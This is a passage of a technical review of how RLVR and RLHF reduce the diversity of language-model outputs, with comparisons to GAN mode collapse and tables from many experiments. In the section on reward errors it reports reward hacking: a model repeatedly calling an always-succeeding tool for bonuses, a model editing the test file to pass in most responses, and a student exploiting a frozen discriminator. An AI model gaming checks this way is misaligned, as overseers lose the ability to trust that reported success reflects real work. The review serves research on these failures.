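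| Training time | Right answer 1 | Right answer 2 | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.003 |
| 23 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.0004 |

The policy eventually approaches (1, 0, 0), even though both right answers earn the same reward. The approach keeps slowing because the gap between the two rates shrinks as fewer errors remain.

Whether the policy collapses depends on the optimisation algorithm, so Sinha and colleagues go too far in concluding that collapse is inevitable under any exploration strategy, regularisation or optimisation algorithm. Their equation assumes that the size of a training step is measured by the change in the logits. The natural gradient, another standard method, measures it by the change in the probabilities, so log p_i changes at the rate r_i − r̄, without the extra factor p_i. The two right answers then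 keep their 5:3 ratio, and the policy ends at (0.625, 0.375, 0), the same distribution as the filtered model.

According to the paper's abstract, the log ratio between the probabilities of two answers changes in proportion to their difference in reward. This is true of the natural gradient, which leaves the ratio between equally good answers unchanged. Neither equation describes a language model exactly, because the same weights produce all its responses, so changing the probability of one response changes the probabilities of many others.

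Adding a KL penalty also changes the outcome. Sinha and colleagues state that their result still holds with KL regularisation, but their proof covers only the average reward. In the three-answer example with β = 0.1, the probability of the first answer rises to about 0.66 and then falls back to 0.625. The penalty reverses the drift only once few errors remain, and a smaller β lets the drift go further. The penalty therefore prevents permanent collapse in this model, but a very small β gives little protection during a run of ordinary length. At β = 0.001, the probability reaches roughly 0.9 before it falls, and a real training run could easily end there.

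Stopping early preserves common answers better than rare ones. At 99% accuracy in the table, the second right answer still has a probability of 0.21, so 16 samples would include it 98% of the time. If the two right answers had started at 0.77 and 0.03, the rarer one would have dropped to 0.008 at 99% accuracy. In the filtered model, its probability would rise to 0.0375.

In a grid experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave two goals the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. A policy trained with GRPO and an entropy bonus found both goals early in training, then reached the one with 35 paths almost every time. Even choosing evenly among the paths would reach that goal five times as often as the other, so a bonus for varied paths does not make the goals equally common.

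### Noise from sampling

The equations for Sinha and colleagues' model average over every answer the policy could give. Actual training uses a few samples at a time, and the resulting noise can reduce diversity by itself. Suppose a policy already gives only correct answers, and each update makes the sampled answer more likely in proportion to its reward of 1. The updates cancel out on average, but each one still shifts probability towards the answer that was sampled. These shifts accumulate as a random walk, and an answer that becomes rare by chance is sampled less often, so it has fewer chances to recover.

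Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, proved a version of this result. They trained a one-layer transformer to find paths between pairs of points in a 100-point network. Once the model makes no errors, the expected divergence between its choices and an even spread over the correct ones never decreases, and in practice it grew. The number of different correct paths among 100 samples kept falling after training accuracy reached 100%, until the model gave only one path per pair. Its accuracy on new pairs also fell. With a KL penalty, the model kept more paths but did not reach full training accuracy.

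This effect depends on the algorithm. Wang and colleagues used the raw reward, whereas GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. If every answer in a group is right, GRPO makes no update from the reward, so the random walk stops. Noise could still matter earlier in training, while some answers are wrong. It might explain why some of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs settled on the number 2 although the base model favoured 1. Sinha and colleagues' equation would not predict that result.

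Wang and colleagues also tried Q-learning, which learns a value for each possible step instead of directly raising the probability of sampled answers. The values of all valid next steps converge to the same number, so training doesn't favor steps that are sampled more often. The method kept many paths when it received a reward for each step, but its accuracy fell to almost zero when it received a reward only for the finished path.

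### Dividing the reward by the frequency

Sinha and colleagues' remedy, inverse probability scaling, removes the advantage of common answers by dividing each answer's reward by its current probability. The logit of answer i then changes at the rate

r_i − p_i·R,

where R is the sum of the rewards of all possible answers. The changes stop when p_i = r_i/R. In the three-answer example, the policy ends at (0.5, 0.5, 0), which is more even than the filtered model. With graded rewards, however, an answer half as good keeps half the probability, so the method shares preference matching's problem with large numbers of mediocre answers.

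The method samples a group of responses to each prompt, counts how often each answer appears, and divides that answer's reward by its frequency. A lower limit on the frequency prevents rare answers from causing huge updates. The rest of the GRPO algorithm stays the same.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with several valid answers, all known in advance. They trained Gemma-3 4B and measured the share of valid answers that its samples recovered. Both versions of GRPO had a KL penalty:

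| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These are large gains, but the result for causal graphs was the best of 15 combinations of group size and frequency limit. The others ranged from 17.6% to 42.2%, and with groups of four responses, the method barely improved on GRPO. The method also has to recognise when two responses give the same answer, which is easy for a graph or a Boolean expression but much harder for a story.

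The same model trained on the same puzzles kept far more valid answers after a change to the reward, so the puzzles and the model's size probably did not make the collapse unavoidable. But the change also gave the policy a target more even than the filtered model's distribution, so we can't tell from the gains how much of GRPO's loss of diversity came from the drift towards common answers.

### Changing the KL penalty

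A forward KL penalty, KL(reference‖policy), might seem to guarantee diversity because it punishes omissions heavily, but GX-Chen and colleagues argued that it need not. With this penalty, the best policy is

π(y) = β·π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Consider again three answers with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9:

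| Penalty | β | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Forward KL | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Reverse KL | 0.01 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 |
| Forward KL | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.01 |

At β = 0.1, the direction of the KL penalty makes little difference. At β = 0.01, the forward penalty leaves more probability on the other answers, but one answer still dominates. The others keep more because their probabilities no longer fall exponentially with the reward gap. If two answers have equal rewards, both penalties preserve the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model. Switching to the forward penalty would therefore not change the relative probabilities of correct answers in the RLVR target.

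Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, blame the reverse KL penalty for forgetting and the loss of diversity in RLVR. In their alternative, they first sample eight answers to each training problem from the starting model. On problems the model fails often enough, they apply ordinary reinforcement learning with no penalty. On problems it nearly always solves, they minimize only a divergence from the starting model, estimated from that model's correct answers. With the forward KL, this amounts to supervised fine-tuning on those answers, a form of rehearsal.

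They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries for a dataset called Bird. They then tested it on Bird, on a second query dataset called Spider, and on six maths benchmarks, where the number of attempts per problem ranged from 8 to 64:

| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Maths, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
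| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL rehearsal | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon rehearsal | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, the reverse KL penalty and forward KL rehearsal gave almost the same pass@16, and both did better than no penalty, so the reverse penalty did not cause the loss of coverage there. The two methods differed on tasks outside the training data, where rehearsal preserved the model's maths ability, which fell furthest with the reverse penalty.

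This experiment changes the training data as well as the direction of the KL. Rehearsal trains the model on correct answers from the starting model, whereas the reverse penalty acts on the current policy's outputs, so the advantage could come mainly from the extra data. Separating easy problems from hard ones was not enough to prevent the loss, since Bird pass@16 fell to 68.1 when Li and colleagues gave the Jensen–Shannon term a weight of only 0.01. Using every problem for both reinforcement learning and rehearsal raised pass@16 to 76.6, above the starting model, but reduced one-attempt accuracy to 57.4.

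### Changing the distance to the target

Kruszewski and colleagues trained policies to match the filtered model using different α-divergences, a family that runs from the forward to the reverse KL. According to Dymetman, settings nearer the forward KL gave more diverse answers but lower precision. The experiment with three-token sequences showed the same trade-off.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also attributes collapse to the reverse KL that training minimises. Its method, DMPO, adds a term to the GRPO loss. For each group of sampled responses, DMPO sets target weights proportional to exp(reward/α), where α is a temperature. The added term penalises the squared differences between these targets and weights based on the policy's average log probability per token.

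DMPO was tested on graph problems, such as finding a short route through a set of cities, which have many valid solutions but few close to the best. Counting invalid solutions as zero, a policy trained with DMPO reached 43.9% of a standard solver's solution quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose from 42.5% to 44.5%.

The results show better solutions, but they are weak evidence of greater diversity. The paper gives no count of the different solutions each policy found, and DMPO had lower entropy than GRPO during training. DMPO's loss is also a squared error within each group of sampled answers, not a forward KL. A true forward KL penalises a policy for good answers it never samples, whereas DMPO can compare only the answers in the group.

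Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, found that a reverse KL penalty did better than a forward one in maths. With Qwen3-1.7B and the same type of estimator, the reverse penalty gave a higher pass@16 on five of six benchmarks, including MATH500 (84.8% against 75.6%), while the forward penalty did better on AIME 2025. They suggest that the forward penalty keeps entropy higher than is useful for maths.

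This result does not directly contradict the rehearsal experiment. Yao and colleagues estimated the forward KL from the current policy's own samples, which gave little information about solutions the policy had stopped producing. Rehearsal uses answers sampled from the starting model, which can include those solutions. Their comparison also used only one small model.

Their main finding is that GRPO's usual penalty does not follow the gradient of the KL-regularised objective, even if the samples come from the current policy. It penalises each token only for its own departure from the reference model, and leaves out the token's effect on how far later text departs. For example, the first words of a solution may commit the model to an unusual method. Their corrected method, FRPO, reduces each token's training signal by β times the sum of log(policy/reference) over that token and all later ones.

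With Qwen3-30B-A3B, FRPO had higher entropy than the usual reverse KL penalty and raised pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 51.3% to 63.9%. With Qwen3-4B, the reverse penalty did better on that benchmark, with 46.5% to FRPO's 41.1%. Compared with no penalty, the reverse penalty raised pass@16 on all six benchmarks for Qwen3-4B and lowered it on all six for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The direction of the KL alone does not predict these results.

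### Pass@k after RLVR

A drift towards common methods could explain why RLVR sometimes lowers pass@k at large k, which the target distribution cannot explain. Suppose a base model uses method A on 60% of its attempts and method B on 40%, and both work on most training problems. Training may favour A just because it is more common. On a new problem that only B solves, the base model has a 99.97% chance of succeeding within 16 attempts. That chance falls to 81% if training reduces B's share to 10%, and to 15% if B's share is 1%. Pass@1 can still rise overall if the model gets better at carrying out method A.

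However, RLVR did not always reduce pass@k in later experiments. In the maths experiments in *The Choice of Divergence*, GRPO lowered Llama's average pass@k across seven benchmarks from 55.1 to 51.8 but raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's from 65.4 to 67.7. Accuracy on single attempts hardly improved for Llama but rose by about 20 points for Qwen. A model that learns to solve many more problems can improve its pass@k even if it loses some of its methods.

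Qwen also did worse on the hardest problems, which its average does not show. Its pass@64 fell from 63.3% to 56.6% on the 2024 AIME competition and from 56.7% to 50.0% on the 2025 one. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so each drop is two problems. With a reverse KL penalty, the score rose to 66.7% on the 2024 set and fell to 40.0% on the 2025 set, so these small tests do not rank the penalties consistently.

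Yao and colleagues' 2026 results are more favourable to RLVR. Pass@16 rose above the base model's on all six maths benchmarks for all three Qwen3 models, with or without the usual KL penalty. Training collapsed only in runs that subtracted the KL penalty from the reward before GRPO normalised it. But Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook RLVR models only at large k, so a gain at k = 16 does not rule out a loss at several hundred attempts.

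## Is a frozen reward model like a discriminator that never moves?

*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) draws an analogy between RLHF and GANs. It describes GAN mode collapse as a generator over-optimising for one discriminator that fails to adapt, and also uses "mode collapse" for a policy that settles on a few high-reward responses. On this view, RLHF is like training a GAN's generator for a long time without updating the discriminator.

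### The same optimisation problem

If a GAN's discriminator stays fixed and gives output x a score s(x), the generator maximises the average of s(x) over its own samples. Without a KL penalty, an RLHF policy maximises the average of r(y) over its own samples. These are the same problem, and the solution puts all the probability on the top-scoring outputs. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this "distribution collapse" and points out that it occurs even if the policy explores perfectly and the reward model captures human preferences exactly.

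*Creativity Has Left the Chat* gives an example with two suggested names, "Jeepiti" with a reward of 1.0 and "Chats and Giggles" with 0.4. Each update adds a response's advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's average, to its logit. If every update includes both names, the gap between their logits grows by 0.6 each time. Starting from equal probabilities, the policy is about 400 times as likely to produce Jeepiti after ten updates. The rewards stay at 1.0 and 0.4 however often the policy repeats a name.

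Goodfellow and colleagues warned against training a generator too long without updating the discriminator, and RLHF trains the language model against a frozen reward model for the whole run. Goodfellow also associates collapse with fixing the scorer first and then letting the generator find its best response, which is the order RLHF follows.

GAN training and RLHF are similar enough to use the same software. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) used standard reinforcement learning tools to train a student model to imitate a teacher. The student is the policy, and a discriminator replaces the reward model. The discriminator is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss to score the teacher's responses above the student's. The main change to the usual training loop is that the discriminator keeps learning as the student trains.

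Unlike a language model, an image generator receives the slope of the discriminator's score, so it can move each image towards a higher score. Text is discrete and has no such slope, so a language model learns only from the scores of responses it has sampled. This remaining difference affects how a model reaches its best response to a fixed scorer, but doesn't change what that response is.

### What the two scorers learn

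The stronger argument against the analogy concerns what a score means. A discriminator can be trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of responses to one prompt, with one response in each pair from the data and the other from the policy π. It learns to give the data response a higher score.

Suppose a pair contains responses a and b. The chance that a came from the data and b from the policy is proportional to data(a)·π(b). The chance of the reverse is proportional to data(b)·π(a). The probability that a is the real one is therefore

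data(a)·π(b) / (data(a)·π(b) + data(b)·π(a)) = σ(log(data(a)/π(a)) − log(data(b)/π(b))).

The discriminator predicts this probability as σ(s(a) − s(b)), and its loss is lowest when the prediction is correct for every pair. The best score is therefore

s(y) = log(data(y)/π(y)) + c,

where c is the same for all responses to the prompt. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, proved this for a finite set of responses, assuming that both distributions give every response some probability and that the score function can take any form. The score of a response falls as the policy produces it more often.

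A preference reward model uses the same loss, but people's choices supply the labels. If a fraction p of people prefers a to b, the reward gap that minimizes this loss is log(p/(1 − p)), which does not depend on the policy's probabilities. Sampling a more often puts it in more comparisons but does not change the fraction of people who prefer it to b.

Ma and colleagues give an example in which the teacher produces response A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the student does the opposite. The table extends this example to other policies and, for the reward model, assumes that 80% of people prefer A to B. The last column adds a KL penalty with β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives A and B equally often.

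| Policy's share of A | Discriminator's score for A minus B | Reward for A minus B | Reward for A minus B, with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +2.77 | +1.39 | +1.52 |
| 50% | +1.39 | +1.39 | +1.39 |
| 80% | 0 | +1.39 | +1.25 |
| 95% | −1.56 | +1.39 | +1.09 |

If the policy gives A too often, an updated discriminator starts to favour B. The reward model favours A as strongly as before.

The last column comes from a formula in the paper by Korbak and colleagues. They rewrite the penalised RLHF objective as ordinary reward maximisation with a new reward,

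r′(y) = r(y) + β·(log π_ref(y) − log π(y)).

The added term falls as the policy produces y more often. By the derivation above, it equals β times the score of an ideal discriminator whose "real data" are the reference model's outputs. RLHF with a KL penalty therefore contains a kind of moving discriminator, and Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving the original model's diversity. But the term is weak when β is small. In the example, A's advantage disappears only when the policy gives A about a million times as often as B. Sinha and colleagues' inverse probability scaling counteracts repetition much more strongly because it divides an answer's reward by its frequency.

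Freezing a discriminator does not by itself cause collapse. Suppose developers train an ideal discriminator against a policy π₀, freeze it, and then continue training with a KL penalty towards π₀. The target distribution is proportional to

π₀(y)·(data(y)/π₀(y))^(1/β).

At β = 1, this is exactly the data distribution. At β = 0.1, in the example where π₀ gives A 20% of the time, the target favours A by about 275 billion to 1. Without the penalty, the policy would give only the response that π₀ most underproduced compared with the data, and that response need not be common or good.

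The main similarities and differences are:

| | GAN | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer's training pairs | Real and generated outputs | Preferred and rejected responses |
| Scorer while the generator or policy trains | Keeps learning | Usually fixed |
| Ideal score depends on | How often the data and the generator produce an output | How people judge an output |
| Scores at the solution | Equal for all outputs | Higher for preferred outputs |
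| Solution | The data distribution | The reference model, reweighted by reward |
| If outputs are narrow | Training has missed the solution | Training may have reached the solution |

*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) describes the RLHF solution as the policy closest to the reference model among all policies with at least a given average reward. This definition does not require the policy to cover all acceptable answers. Better training may therefore bring an RLHF policy closer to a narrow target, whereas it can restore a GAN's missing modes.

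### Does the favoured output change?

A GAN generator can cycle because the discriminator lowers the score of whatever the generator currently overproduces. A frozen reward model scores an answer the same however often the policy produces it. If the objective is fixed, small, exact gradient steps always increase it, so the policy cannot return to a distribution it has left. The policy's most likely answer may change early in training, but it should then stay the same.

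d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, found this kind of persistence with a fixed checking program. Their benchmark, ModeBench, contains problems with several right answers, such as colouring a graph. The program reports both whether an answer is right and which solution it is. They measured diversity as

1 − Σ q_c²,

where q_c is the share of correct responses that use solution c. This is the chance that two correct responses use different solutions.

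Training Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms on five types of task reduced diversity in 14 of 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way, but after training with one of the algorithms, it did so for as few as 22. Answers that took an early lead tended to become dominant, as Sinha and colleagues had predicted.

Separately trained models converged on different solutions, so the combined responses of two models covered more solutions than those of either model alone. This resembles GANs, where the mode a generator collapses to can depend on the details of training.

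*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports instability when the discriminator trains alongside the policy. Its method, VARL, trains language models on a task reward multiplied by the discriminator's probability that the output is a human demonstration. When the discriminator was given full stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. Training was more stable when the discriminator was given short descriptions of the stories instead. The swings resemble GAN cycling, although a change in length is not necessarily a change between kinds of story.

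No published experiment seems to have tracked a policy's most likely answer throughout training against a frozen preference reward model. For RLHF itself, the prediction that the policy won't cycle therefore rests on the mathematics and on results from fixed checking programs.

### Does the loss follow β?

An ordinary GAN has no KL penalty. In RLHF, a larger penalty weight β should usually preserve more diversity, except where it also preserves a strong imbalance in the reference model.

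*SuperHF* (2023) tested β values from 0 to 0.5 in a method that repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own high-scoring outputs. Without a penalty, the model earned the highest rewards but wrote very similar completions. At β = 0.35, it wrote completions almost as varied as those of the original LLaMA model and earned only slightly lower rewards. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that raising β from 0.05 to 0.075 made outputs more diverse but reduced alignment quality. Raising the sampling temperature during training from 0.8 to 1.0 had a smaller effect.

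The same trade-off occurs in RLVR. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, d'Aliberti and colleagues found that a stronger penalty preserved more solutions but lowered pass@8. Wang and colleagues concluded that the penalty helps when the base model is already capable, but can prevent a weak one from learning.

Other results are less consistent. Kirk and colleagues saw per-input diversity fall as β increased, and Yao and colleagues found that the usual penalty raised pass@16 for one Qwen3 model but lowered it for another. On balance, the evidence supports the prediction, but it doesn't identify the cause of the lost diversity, because the penalty opposes any movement away from the reference model, whether it comes from a narrow target or a drift towards common answers.

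### Does longer training help?

In a GAN, more training can bring back a missing mode because the discriminator gives it a high score. But if the generator and discriminator keep adjusting to each other without converging, the generator may lose another mode at the same time. A fixed reward does not correct for missing modes in this way.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that longer training can worsen the loss of diversity in a simple policy that chooses among several right answers and a wrong one. Under REINFORCE (a basic policy-gradient algorithm) or GRPO, with small enough steps and no KL penalty, the probability of a single answer approaches 1. GRPO stops updating the policy when every answer in a sampled group is right, but only temporarily, because the wrong answer always keeps some probability in this model and eventually gets sampled again.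 The theorem applies to unlimited training and doesn't show how quickly a real model would collapse.

Once a solution is rare, even taking more samples may not produce it. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested the released version of GPT-5.6 Sol on Python problems that had several hundred different solutions on average. In 512 attempts, it gave only one to four of them. The test does not show which part of the model's training caused this.

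With a KL penalty, longer training should eventually undo any drift past the target distribution, but it would not widen a narrow target. There seems to be no published case of a language model recovering lost modes just by training longer against the same frozen reward model.

Changing the training method can reduce the loss of diversity. d'Aliberti and colleagues stored one correct example of each solution that the policy found, and trained on all the stored solutions equally. On harder graph-colouring problems, this raised the effective number of solutions from 1.04 to 1.55 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. With right-or-wrong rewards, the objective does not favour any correct solution over another, so the loss of diversity is a training failure, as it is in a GAN. Replaying the stored solutions also adds a direct incentive to keep all of them, so it does more than fix the optimisation.

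### Where were the lost modes?

The modes that a GAN loses are still in its training data, so every discriminator update can include examples of them. The standard RLHF objective uses no human-written examples while the policy trains, so an answer that the policy stops giving may remain only in the reference model.

The KL penalty can therefore preserve only the variety that the reference model has. In the ModeBench experiments, the reference model was varied enough on Python problems and an ingredient-choosing task for the penalty to preserve more diversity than replay. On the other tasks, the penalty could not supply solutions that the reference model lacked, but replay could keep new ones that the policy found during training. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3's Think lineage lost most of its diversity during SFT, so a KL penalty towards the SFT model could not have restored that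 diversity.

It is less clear whether preference data contain the answers that RLHF loses. If they do, the reward model may have learned that people like those answers less, or its scores may be too inaccurate to show that people like them equally well. No published study seems to have compared the lost answers with the preference data mode by mode.

### When the score is wrong

So far, the top-scoring answer could be one that people really prefer. But a reward model can give a bad answer a high score by mistake, and the policy may then converge on that answer. Korbak and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from distribution collapse.

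A policy can lose diversity by exploiting an error in the reward model or by converging on an answer that people really prefer. The first case resembles GAN collapse more closely. If people judged the policy's latest outputs, they would reject the exploit, and a reward model retrained on those judgements would give it a lower score. A GAN discriminator also lowers the score of an output that the generator overproduces, although it responds to the output's frequency rather than its quality. In the second case, new judgements would confirm the preferred answer's high score.

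*Learning to Present* (2026) describes a severe collapse in a model trained to make slide presentations with software tools. The tool for reviewing slides always reported success, and each successful step earned a bonus of 0.01, so the model learned to call that tool repeatedly. Meanwhile, the average reward rose from about −1.0 towards zero, which looked like progress. The large variation in rewards around step 300 came from leftover behaviour of the base model, though it looked like healthy diversity. Training used no KL penalty, and by steps 400–449 the collapse was entrenched.

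Chi and colleagues compared a frozen discriminator with one that kept learning. To make the frozen one, they fine-tuned a student on the teacher's responses, trained a discriminator on the student's outputs for two epochs, and then used it as a fixed reward model. After about 300 steps of reinforcement learning, the student began to exploit it with responses that were unlike the teacher's and ran to as many as 1,300 tokens. When the discriminator kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. This is good evidence that freezing the discriminator allowed the exploit. Chi and colleagues did not measure diversity in this comparison, so it does not show whether updating the discriminator would preserve more kinds of answer.

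Damani and colleagues found a similar effect with a flawed checking program. Their model had to solve arithmetic puzzles in code, but it could also pass by editing the test file. With ordinary RLVR, the model cheated in over 96% of responses, whether β was 0, 0.001 or 0.01. With VARL, cheating rose around step 30 but soon fell, ending at about 1%. Damani and colleagues suggest that the discriminator learned to recognise cheating once it became common.

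The density ratio makes this explanation plausible. About 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating. If half of the policy's passing responses were cheats, an ideal discriminator would give a cheat a 0.17 probability of being a demonstration, from 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), and an honest solution 0.64. But it would not push cheating below 10%, because at lower rates it would score cheats higher than honest solutions. The trained discriminator was therefore stricter than the theory implies.

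The KL penalty failed here because it was much smaller than the reward for cheating. If the starting model cheated 10% of the time, a policy could cheat every time with a KL divergence of only log 10, or 2.3. At β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.023 points, compared with a reward of 1 for passing. Even a very rare exploit can come to dominate the outputs. If the reference model gives an output once in a million responses, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 1 point above all others, the target at β = 0.05 gives it 99.8% of the probability.

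However, exploiting an error does not always make outputs less diverse. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not stop a policy from exploiting heavy-tailed reward errors, which are rare but sometimes enormous. Suppose a one-in-a-million output has a score 10,000 points too high. Raising its probability to 0.1% adds about 10 points to the average reward but increases the KL divergence by only about 0.006. Developers often adjust β to keep the KL divergence near a chosen value, and such a limit could allow this exploit while leaving 99.9% of the policy's responses unchanged. Measured diversity would barely change, even though almost all the gain in reward would come from the error.

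## Can a score for one output at a time preserve diversity?

An ordinary discriminator and an ordinary reward model both take one output and return one number. If a policy generates the same joke 16 times, the reward model scores each copy separately, and GRPO compares the 16 scores without comparing the jokes themselves. Repetition can affect a discriminator's scores only through retraining, so it cannot affect the scores of a frozen reward model.

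Suppose two jokes each have a reward of 1, and the policy tells the first with probability p and the second otherwise. The average reward is 1 for every p, so an even split earns no more than telling one joke every time. Now suppose we score two independently sampled responses together, giving 1 if the jokes differ and 0 if they match. The average score is then 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. A set-level score, which depends on several outputs together, can therefore favour a mixture.

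*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans et al., 2016) explains why retraining the discriminator may not be enough. When a generator is close to collapse, the discriminator's gradient points in similar directions for many samples, and nothing pushes the samples apart. After the collapse, the discriminator learns to reject the one image the generator makes. But identical samples get identical gradients, so they all move to the same new image.

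### GAN discriminators that compare samples

Salimans and colleagues proposed minibatch discrimination, which gives the discriminator a measure of how close each sample is to the others in its batch. One layer converts sample xᵢ into a matrix Mᵢ, using learned weights. For each row b of the matrix, it then computes

o(xᵢ)_b = Σ exp(−‖M_{i,b} − M_{j,b}‖₁), summed over the samples j in the batch,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between two rows. An identical sample adds 1 to the sum, and a very different one adds almost 0. The discriminator still scores each sample separately, but it uses these sums as extra features. Real and generated samples are in separate batches, so it can learn that unusually large sums are a sign of generated data.

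*PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) uses a simpler design. Its discriminator takes m samples at once, either all real or all generated, and gives the whole pack one score. Only the discriminator's input layer has to be larger.

They illustrated the effect with data spread evenly between 0 and 1. One generator never produces numbers below 0.2. Another covers the whole range but puts 70% of its outputs in the upper half. Both have a total variation distance of 0.2 from the data, which means that the probability of any set of outputs differs by at most 0.2 between the generator and the data. The distance rises to 0.36 for the first generator and 0.24 for the second when samples are compared in pairs, and to 0.59 and 0.34 in packs of four. Packing therefore penalises a missing mode more than a milder imbalance, although the best generator is still the one that matches the data.

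Lin and colleagues tested both methods on the 1,000 modes of Stacked MNIST, first with larger networks and then with the small ones that Metz and colleagues had designed:

| Discriminator | Larger networks | Small, one quarter of generator's size | Small, half of generator's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample at a time | 79 | 79 | 488 |
| Minibatch discrimination | 25 | 264 | 837 |
| Two samples packed | 1,000 | 485 | 841 |
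| Four samples packed | 1,000 | 667 | 820 |

Extra capacity does not explain the gains from packing. In the larger networks, packing four samples added only 0.3% to the discriminator's weights, while minibatch discrimination made the discriminator 11 times as large. That size may be why minibatch discrimination trained unstably in these networks and covered fewer modes than the ordinary GAN. On photographs of faces, with the smallest discriminator tested, every batch of 1,024 images from the ordinary GAN contained near-duplicates, compared with a third of the batches when two samples were packed.

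In *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017), Karras, Aila and colleagues reduced the comparison to a single number. Their minibatch standard deviation layer measures how much each feature varies across the batch, averages the results, and adds the average to the discriminator's features. StyleGAN later used the same layer, which has no weights to learn. On Stacked MNIST, the average number of modes generated rose from 857 to 881 with the layer, but the reported spread was 40–50 modes, so the gain could be noise. The test also used the smaller of Metz and colleagues' two discriminators, which has only about 500 weights.

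GANs can also avoid mode collapse without comparing generated samples with each other. Huang and colleagues removed the standard deviation layer as unnecessary because their version of the relativistic loss covered every mode without it. The discriminator keeps learning in all these GANs, so they cannot show what a set-level score would do without adversarial training. Language models make it possible to test this because their reward model can stay frozen.

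### Language-model rewards that compare responses

DPO usually trains a model to prefer the response with the highest reward to the one with the lowest. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, changed how to choose the pair. Their method, DivPO, works as follows:

1. Sample several responses to a prompt and score them with a fixed reward model.
2. Put the responses near the top of the reward range in one group and those near the bottom in another.
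3. Prefer the rarest response in the top group to the most common one in the bottom group.
4. Train on this pair with the usual DPO loss.

The measure of rarity can be word frequency, a language model's judgement, or the probability that the policy itself gives to the response.

Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a person with a first name, a birthplace and an occupation, and gave every answer in the right format the same reward. The original model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. They drew 10,000 answers from each model and, for each attribute, divided the number of different values by the number of valid answers. Averaged over the three attributes, this ratio was 24% for the original model, 9% after DPO and 54% after DivPO, when both methods trained on fresh samples from the current policy.

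These percentages exaggerate the harm from DPO because only 46% of the original model's answers were valid, and a smaller sample contains fewer repeats. On average, the model produced about 1,100 different values before further training, about 850 after DPO and about 5,400 after DivPO, so DivPO's gain is still large.

In a second task, the models listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. DivPO's lists were 74.6% more varied than DPO's, and their average reward was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words and used "witness" 11 times. The DivPO lists contained 58 different words and had the same average reward.

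Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, built the comparison into the reward itself. Their method, DARLING, samples eight responses to each prompt. A classifier trained on human judgements decides which of them are equivalent, and each response earns

quality × (share of the other responses that are not equivalent to it).

If the policy gives answer c with probability p_c, that answer's average reward is r_c·(1 − p_c), which falls as the answer becomes more common. For three answers with rewards of 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, training without a KL penalty settles where all three have the same average reward, at probabilities of about 0.34, 0.40 and 0.26. The ordinary RLHF target at β = 0.01 gave the second answer a probability of more than 99.9%.

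Li and colleagues trained two Llama models with the same frozen reward model for every reinforcement learning method. They counted distinct answers on NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended requests, and measured quality by the win rate on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o was the judge:

| Training | 8B: distinct answers | 8B: win rate | 70B: distinct answers | 70B: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 31.9% | 2.95 | 44.6% |
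| GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% | – | – |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 4.26 | 80.4% |

"None" means the released Llama models, which had already been post-trained, so the table does not show how much diversity earlier stages removed.

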